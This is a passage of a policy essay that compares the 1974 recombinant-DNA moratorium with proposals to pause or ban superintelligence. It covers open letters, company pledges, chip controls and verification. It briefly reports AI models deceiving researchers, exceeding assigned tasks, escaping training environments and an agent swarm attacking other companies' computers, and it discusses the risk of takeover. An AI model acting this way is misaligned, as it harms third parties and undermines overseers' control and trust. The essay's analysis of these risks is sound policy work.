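So a perfect match would not be very surprising even if all four conditions were useless. The real comparison is even weaker evidence, because one can adjust the meaning of "practitioner" after seeing who broke the agreement, as the account above partly does.

The cases are also not a fair sample. They became famous because scientists stopped or because somebody conspicuously did not. If a group of chemists privately agreed never to make some compound, and kept their word, historians may never hear of it. They also usually don't hear of appeals that were never sent, like the one Pollack drafted in 1971. When Greely looked for examples in 2015, he found so few that he thought it impossible to draw any conclusions about whether the Asilomar process works.

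## Have the people building frontier AI agreed to stop?

The people most likely to build superintelligence work for frontier developers, the companies and state bodies able to train the most capable AI models. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Some of their leaders and more than a thousand of their employees have signed an appeal about the speed of AI research, but it doesn't call for them to stop anything.

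The word "practitioner" is also harder to apply in AI than it was in 1974. Berg ran his own laboratory and could end an experiment himself. At an AI company, thousands of employees do the work, but a few executives control it.

### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

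More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two signers ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. But Stability AI was known for making pictures, and neither company had a rival to GPT-4, so both had little to stop, as Hogness did in 1974. The Decoder, an AI news site, found three DeepMind researchers and one Google developer on the early list, and nobody from OpenAI. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared, but someone had added it as a joke, according to the news report *Elon Musk AI researchers pause research open letter*.

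No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December to compete with GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after he signed the letter calling for a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so it may have unintentionally complied with part of the request for a while.

Six months is shorter than the 224 days that biologists waited, so keeping a pause short is evidently not enough to make laboratories agree to it. In the earlier formula, a laboratory waits if c × T < H. T was small, but c was large because these companies sold better models. Many of their leaders also thought H was close to zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time (Amodei, 2026). The models of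 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The case is weaker evidence about whether a short pause helps when other conditions are present, because hardly anyone who controlled the work had agreed to a pause of any length. The signers had also called for a pause of "at least" six months and planned no meeting like Asilomar to decide what came next.

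### A ban on superintelligence, 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and say nobody should lift it until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". One signer stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

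Most of the famous signers had no AI research to give up, so signing didn't require them to change their work. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, the American political strategist. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI.

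Academic AI researchers gave up slightly more by signing. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Several researchers based in China also signed. But no university can afford to train a frontier model, so professors who signed could continue nearly all their existing projects. At most, signing made it awkward for them to take a job at one of the AI companies later.

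Hinton is also a former employee. He worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. If he sacrificed anything, it was then. Berg had also made his main sacrifice years before he signed, but when he signed he still had a laboratory that could have done the forbidden experiments.

None of these prominent signers was working for a frontier developer. An employee who signed would have been asking for a ban on something his employer was trying to build. That might take some courage, but he could have kept doing his job without breaking his word. The signers wanted a prohibition but did not promise to act as if it already existed, and they did not object to training models that fall short of superintelligence, which is what the companies do every day.

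### What the employees signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal published in July 2026 by 1,171 staff of the frontier developers, warned that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing such research. By 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the appeal, 1,324 staff had signed it.

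It would be hard to assemble a stronger list of AI practitioners. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on 28 July, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 people who had signed by then did so anonymously, so outsiders could not hold them to what they signed.

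The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI division had signed the letter. He adds that a far larger share of the best-known people signed, and that the only conspicuous absence he notices is xAI.

But the signers had agreed only that somebody should prepare a way to slow down. Fortune (2026) described the statement as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, thinks it attracted so many names because people could sign without agreeing that the time had come. Baltimore gave a similar reason for keeping the 1974 list short. That list still ruled out two kinds of experiment, whereas an engineer who signed the statement in July could start training a larger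 model immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic were comfortable enough with the wording to endorse it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Cohen had also negotiated over the text he signed, but the final version forbade some experiments he was able to do.

The signers disagreed about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, was apparently still looking for big improvements in training, but said he used to wish they were easier to find and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

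Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, complained that the statement played down the danger. He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

An employee who agrees with Soares can at least stop his own work. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Janet Mertz similarly gave up a good thesis project in 1971, and the experiment did not happen because she was the person who was going to do it. But Anthropic had more than 5,000 other employees, and someone else could take over Coxon's work. Employees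 could stop a project only if many of them refused together, and the July statement did not ask them to.

Axios describes the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. If the signers meant what they wrote, their situation is closer to an assurance game, in which a believable promise from a rival gives a company reason to wait rather than hurry. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which fits either game.

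### What the heads of the companies have offered

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, had all said they broadly agreed with it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that the day may be remembered as the one when AI changed. Amodei was alarmed partly by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers without being told to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

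Yet he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them like employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

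OpenAI came a little closer to a conditional offer. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports this alongside the views of executives who want no joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory already had the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself.

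Meta's chief scientist had asked for ways to slow the whole field, but seven weeks later its chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown. At xAI, Musk favored one, but his staff were missing from the July list. Rivals learn little from the signature of someone who does the work if another person decides whether it continues.

Amodei thinks a law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Without such a law, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the race with other laboratories, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

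Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, works out how little this might buy. If six generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, the promise delays that point by

6 × 14 = 84 days.

On the same assumption, the longer waits would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström recognizes that even 84 days is a generous estimate, because it assumes that nothing improves during the wait. Anthropic's promise covers only the new model, so its researchers can spend those two weeks making progress with the previous one.

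Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably answer that Anthropic isn't on such a course, and that if it dropped out, less careful companies would set the pace. They disagree partly about the size of the danger and partly about whether other developers would stop too. If a public halt by the leading company frightened governments into acting, it could matter far more than that company's few months' lead over the next one.

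The companies' written policies have also become more conditional. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to loosen its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that one company stopping while others raced ahead would not help. Both changes make sense for a company that expects to be the only one waiting, but they also give other companies more reason to expect that it won't wait.

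Some critics doubt that the offers are sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they just wanted rules that favored them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The company went ahead in November. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That may be a real sacrifice, but it affected how OpenAI raised money, and its researchers could keep training models.

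### When one company holds back one model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

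Here OpenAI did more than talk, and it presumably lost some sales. But it had already built the model, and it had released three others that month. In November it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improvement. Like a carmaker that cancels a model after finding faulty brakes, OpenAI behaved responsibly and also protected its reputation, but it did not agree to stop making its product.

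OpenAI also asked nothing of its rivals and got nothing from them. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous level of ability in months 10, 11 and 12. If the first delays by six weeks, or even gives up for good, the world gains only one month, because the second gets there in month 11. If all three delay by six weeks, the world gains the full six weeks, and if all three give up, none of them gets there. These figures leave out any effect of one company's restraint on the others, which could slow them down or speed them up. When Berg shelved his SV40 experiment in 1971, he left an opening that Cohen and Boyer soon used.

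Anthropic seems to have made a bigger sacrifice. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked losing nearly half of it. Taking that risk suggests that he means what he says about the danger.

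During the delay, Anthropic staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and can end it when it likes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and that this pushes others to race too.

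A joint pause would at least be easier for outsiders to check than the 1974 moratorium was. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, while Berg's committee had no inspectors. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf objects that bank examiners have influence because the government can punish a bank. A more basic problem is that the companies haven't promised each other to stop anything, so the evaluators have no joint pause to check.

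### Signers with nothing to stop

People who signed the 2025 statement could fairly object that this misses their purpose. Some signers, such as Prince Harry, don't build AI, so nobody needed them to promise to stop. According to its introduction, the statement is meant to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. If enough voters and legislators notice, legislators can pass a law that binds the companies whether or not anyone there has signed.

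On this view, having no work of one's own at stake may even help, as Pollack and Lewis argued about gene splicing. Karpf similarly argues that the public can't rely on the AI industry to rein itself in. A law would also apply to Zuckerberg, who has turned down a voluntary agreement. The 1974 signers had no way to stop a biologist who ignored them.

That is a good defense, but it means the 2025 statement needs a different test of success. The 1974 letter succeeded if biologists put off experiments they would otherwise have done, while a statement aimed at the public succeeds if it changes opinions or laws. Neither the number of signatures nor the worldwide press coverage that the Future of Life Institute reported shows whether it did. In a survey the institute carried out before publishing the statement, 64 percent of Americans were against developing superintelligence until it is proven safe,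 or ever, and only 5 percent were content with the way things were going, so most respondents already agreed with the signers.

There is better evidence that the employees' appeal reached a legislator. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, quotes him endorsing the petition a week after it came out and calling for mandatory rules. He stressed that the warnings came from the people building AI, so practitioners' names may carry extra weight even with people who cannot train a model. But the reason he gave was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had just escaped from their training environments and hacked real organizations, so he might have said much the same without the petition.

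## How do the number of developers and the length of the pause differ for superintelligence?

The mandatory rules that Gottheimer wants would need to bind only a handful of companies, while the Berg letter had to reach perhaps a few dozen laboratories. In this respect, superintelligence looks easier to stop than gene splicing was. But the biologists had little money at stake, expected a decision within months and could tell which experiments the letter covered. AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and the 2025 statement gives no end date and no way to tell which models would break the rule.

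### Many researchers, few developers

A reliable worldwide count of AI researchers is hard to find, but the employees' appeal of July 2026 gives a rough lower bound. Estimates of the share of staff who signed it imply about 5,400 employees at Anthropic and about 10,000 each at OpenAI and in Google's AI division. Some of these roughly 25,000 people work in sales or payroll, but the figure leaves out Meta, xAI, every Chinese company and every university. Many more people can modify a model someone else trained. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on one sharing site.

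Very few organizations can train a frontier model from scratch. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's ranking, with one from Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For China, Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article on American export controls, lists DeepSeek and six startups known as the "Six Tigers". These seven, the five American developers, Alibaba and Amazon make fourteen.

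In the assurance game described earlier, a developer with four rivals should wait if each of them is a little over 90 percent likely to wait, and with thirteen rivals the figure is about 97 percent. Those conditions are easier to meet than the ones a biologist with 49 rivals faced, but a single breach could do far more harm. Grace imagines that laboratories leak an organism about once a month and that new precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the problem if the organism caused stomach aches, but would only delay disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilization. A pause that thirteen of fourteen developers keep might also only delay disaster.

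The fourteenth developer doesn't have to be one of the leaders. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the dates on which open-weight and proprietary models reached the same test scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap for hacking and computer security.

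If the leaders stopped for 224 days, as the biologists did, and Kimi's developer kept up its pace, Kimi's developer would catch up after 93 days and end the pause 131 days ahead. In practice it would probably slow down, because Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and there would be no better ones to learn from. But even at half its present pace, it would catch up after 186 days. A voluntary pause among American companies would therefore have to be short or include China.

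Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Cohen tried to stop recipients of the plasmid pSC101 from passing it on because a plasmid copies itself, but a file of weights is even easier to copy.

### Could chips do what pSC101 did?

For almost a year, anyone who wanted to clone DNA in a plasmid had to go to Cohen and accept his conditions. AI developers depend on advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, while all Chinese companies together owned about 5 percent.

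In one way, chips are easier to control than the plasmid pSC101 was. A laboratory that received a trace of pSC101 could grow as much as it wanted, but a company can't grow more chips from the ones it has. Making the densest chips also requires advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and American export controls restrict their sale to China.

The supplier is a bigger problem, because Nvidia is in the business of selling chips, whereas Cohen worried about some uses of his plasmid. A government could set conditions on chip sales instead, but the American government has used its export controls to slow down China while American developers buy as many chips as they can afford. Anthropic has urged it to tighten those controls so that democracies have a commanding lead in AI by 2028.

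A halt to chip sales would also leave existing chips running. The chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 would fill about eighteen data centers the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts at 81,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.1 million. A pause would therefore have to restrict what owners do with their chips. Cohen had no way to check what people did with pSC101 either.

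Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but thinks smuggling is unlikely to close the gap of millions of chips between Chinese and American companies. That is more reassuring to people who want America to stay ahead than to people who want nobody to build superintelligence, because one year's smuggled chips might be enough for a site nearly as large as Horinger, though some were an older and weaker model.

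Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the owner can cut off a customer at once. Parekh reports that the American government and AI companies moved in November to block smuggling, rental, and the use of American models' outputs for training.

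China's own AI chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's latest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of its Nvidia counterpart, so Huawei's total output is about 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Chips might therefore remain a point of control for longer than pSC101, to which biologists had an alternative within about a year.

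But a Chinese developer could break a ban even if Huawei doesn't match Nvidia's output. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to put 160,000 of Huawei's new chips in one data center. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

Better training methods may be the hardest problem for chip controls to overcome. Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders with a small fraction of the chips, and Luong partly credits their habit of publishing models for others to improve. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number every year. After three years it would take 12,500, which would fill about a third of one building at Horinger. The rate is hypothetical, but any steady improvement will eventually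 make a fixed limit on chips useless. Chip controls therefore suit a pause of a year or two much better than a ban with no end date.

### Who would have to stop paying?

The NIH and the MRC, which had no products to sell, paid for much of the research that the 1974 letter affected. This gave them the power to enforce the pause, though they hardly used it. No funder has the same power over AI companies, which raise money from many investors and increasingly earn it from customers.

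Far more money is also involved. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, and that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Stanford report. Epoch AI expects global spending on chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world economic output.

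Customers have begun to repay some of this. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. By August it was above $65 billion, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. At that rate the company would take in about

$65 billion × 224 / 365 ≈ $40 billion

during a pause as long as the biologists'. It wouldn't lose all of that by stopping the training of new models, because customers could keep using the old ones. If every rival stopped too, it might lose very little. But if one rival didn't, many customers could switch within weeks. A biologist who waited alone risked losing credit for a discovery. A company that waits alone could lose its income while it still owes rent on its data centers.

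The cloud companies are in the position closest to the NIH's. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their computing power, mostly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If these five refused to host forbidden work, both developers would have great trouble doing it. But the five have little reason to refuse, because they built the data centers to rent them out, and Google is also racing to build the same kind of model.

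Governments could force developers to pause, but the governments that matter want the technology. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in AI computing over five years. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the hearing's title as "Protecting America's AI Advantage". Senators of both parties complained that Nvidia had let China get too many chips. In 1974 the main governments involved mostly left the matter to scientists and research councils, and few people thought that delaying the cloning of SV40 would harm national security.

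### Until when?

The Berg letter called for the pause to last until there was better knowledge or better containment. It didn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met, but biologists could expect an answer at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

The signers of the 2025 statement want both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone lifts the ban. Hunt repeats both conditions in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which calls for Britain to lead such an effort. Nobody has said which scientists would have to agree, what share of them would make a consensus, or whether "the public" means Americans or everyone. At Asilomar, Berg could count the hands raised against him in a room of about 150 people. Nobody has called a meeting where AI researchers would vote like this.

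The word "and" makes a large difference to the wait. Suppose each condition has a 20 percent chance of coming true in any year, independently of the other, and stays true afterwards. If either is enough, the average wait is

1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8 years.

If both are necessary, it is

5 + 5 − 2.8 = 7.2 years.

The figures are invented, and the real chances may be much lower. Under the delay formula from the section on length, a company that expects to wait seven years has far more reason to go ahead than a biologist who expected to wait seven months.

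The 2025 conditions are closer to the request from Science for the People, which wanted the 1974 pause to last until the public had more say. The biologists ignored that request and went back to work. Supporters of the 2025 statement could answer that the biologists were wrong to do so, since the people who would bear the risk had almost no say. They could add that a fixed end date makes no sense for a danger nobody knows how to control, because companies might just wait for the date to pass. These are good reasons for a law, but they give a company little reason to comply voluntarily.

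Scientists may also struggle to reach a consensus. Despite Watson's complaint that nobody could measure the risks, the biologists at Asilomar reached one, partly by turning to biological containment. AI researchers can test safety methods on weaker models, but a method that controls those models might fail on one that is smarter than the people testing it.

### What seven months means now

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give a way to compare the speed of the two fields. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and measure "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. In November they reported that horizons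 were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109 days, on a set made up largely of software tasks. The 1974 pause would therefore span

224 / 109 ≈ 2.05 doublings,

which multiplies the horizon by 2^2.05 ≈ 4.1. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks. Two doublings would bring that to about 111 hours, nearly three working weeks.

The number of doublings is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so 224 days would contain between 1.9 and 2.3 doublings. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

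Test results may also overstate how well models do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. He also finds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the trend predicts. If he is right, the length of real research tasks that models can complete doubles less than twice in seven months.

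Even one doubling would make a secret breach very valuable. In 1974 a virologist who cheated for seven months might have published one or two papers ahead of everyone else. A developer that kept training while its rivals waited could end up with a model that handles tasks four times as long, and could use that model to speed up its own research. The list of experiments the biologists wrote in April was also still roughly current when they argued about it in February. If AI companies stopped only their largest training runs and kept improving their methods, a similar list could be badly out of date after the same ten months.

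### A molecule and a model

A biologist could recognize a Type 2 experiment from the DNA going into the tube. Recognizing a Type 1 experiment took more knowledge, but a specialist could usually find out before starting whether the letter covered an experiment.

An engineer can't recognize superintelligence that way. Developers find out what a model can do mostly by training and testing it, and there is no agreed test for outperforming humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale of ability with equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark score is related to ability, but ten more points might reflect a large improvement in one case and a trivial one in another.

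Tests also get more expensive as models improve. Timing two experts on each of forty month-long tasks would mean paying for about 12,800 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. Tasks that call for judgment are even harder to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and programming while experts still argued over whether it was superintelligent.

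The practical solution is to forbid an earlier step that people can recognize. The Berg committee did this when it ruled out making Type 2 molecules before anyone knew whether they would harm a patient. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on the computing power used in training, since engineers know how many chips they are using. As methods improved, developers could gradually build dangerous models within the limit. The limit would also forbid many harmless models. The committee had to accept the same drawback, since most Type 2 molecules turned out to be harmless.

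A limit on building data centers would be even easier to check, because anyone can see construction. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill makes clear that Congress would decide when the halt ends. But developers could keep training larger models in the data centers they already have.

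### What would give a breach away?

The 1974 pause had no inspectors, and people would have learned of a breach through papers, suppliers or gossip. Large AI sites are easier to find than a tube of recombinant DNA in a freezer. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the data centers at Horinger to estimate their electrical capacity from the number and size of the cooling units. They could tell that buildings were in use from water vapor above a cooling tower and from the colored traces that moving fans left in an image.

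Their method finds the site but gives only a rough estimate of its computing power. They are 90 percent confident that Horinger has the equivalent of between 36,000 and 141,000 H100 chips. If a treaty allowed the equivalent of 100,000 per site, the images wouldn't show whether China was complying. They also can't show what the chips are doing. A data center could answer customers' questions by day and train a forbidden model at night, and it would look much the same from space.

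Publication would help less than it did in 1974. Scientists had to publish to get credit, while a company can keep its best model private and still profit from it. Raschka compares scores that, he points out, developers may have reached earlier with unreleased models. Gossip might work better, because training a frontier model involves many people, and AI employees have already shown they will speak up. But news of the UCSF breach didn't reach print until 238 days after the researchers learned they had to stop. At the current rate, an AI company could gain more than two doublings in that time.

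Independent evaluators working inside the companies would provide the best evidence, as long as they could publish it. Newsroom America describes METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic as heavily redacted. The redactions may be reasonable to protect trade secrets, but rivals deciding whether to keep waiting would need to see more.

### From fifteen years away to next year

In 2015 Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She found that both dangers were new and hard to assess, and that people could not safely learn from their mistakes with either. She saw the largest difference in timing. AI safety researchers were mostly preparing for something at least fifteen years away, while the biologists faced experiments people were about to do. Baltimore told her that the scientists at Asilomar spent little time on dangers five or more years off because they were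 busy with what was already possible. Grace also noted that leading biologists had themselves warned of the danger, whereas AI researchers rarely led the effort on AI risk.

Both differences have shrunk. Heads of AI companies and many of their employees now warn about the danger and often describe it as near. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that AI was advancing at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz says a simple projection puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that something could slow progress.

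People take a pause more seriously when the danger is near. Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 because Mertz was about to do the experiment. But when the danger is near, so is the reward, and that tempted the researchers at UCSF to keep working on their insulin clones. The mirror-life signers had little to lose by giving up something that was at least ten years away. AI companies that believe they are a year from superintelligence would be giving up the most valuable product anyone has ever tried to build.

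Grace also considered whether the biologists could have stopped their field indefinitely if the experiments had looked too dangerous. She thought the success of the 1974 pause was little evidence that they could have, because a complete halt would have been a vast sacrifice. That still seems right, and it applies even more strongly to superintelligence.

### Companies, Congress and China

A halt could still come about in other ways, such as a deal among the few leading companies. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also stopped. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Musk had said he would slow AI down if he could. If all three meant it, each mainly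 needed assurance that the others would do the same.

But Hassabis and Amodei included other countries in their conditions, so a deal among American companies would not meet those conditions. Amodei has since called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A private deal would also be hard to keep once a Chinese company with an open-weight model came within weeks of the leaders.

A law could bind companies that refuse a deal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty"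 for companies. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Unlike the signers of the 2025 statement, Sanders and Casar specify who would decide when the pause on other AI could end.

Their definition of superintelligence is a weakness because it leaves a lot of uncertainty about what counts as a crime that carries 20 years in prison. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify, and a defense lawyer could cite METR's results on judgment to argue that they don't. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test in full.

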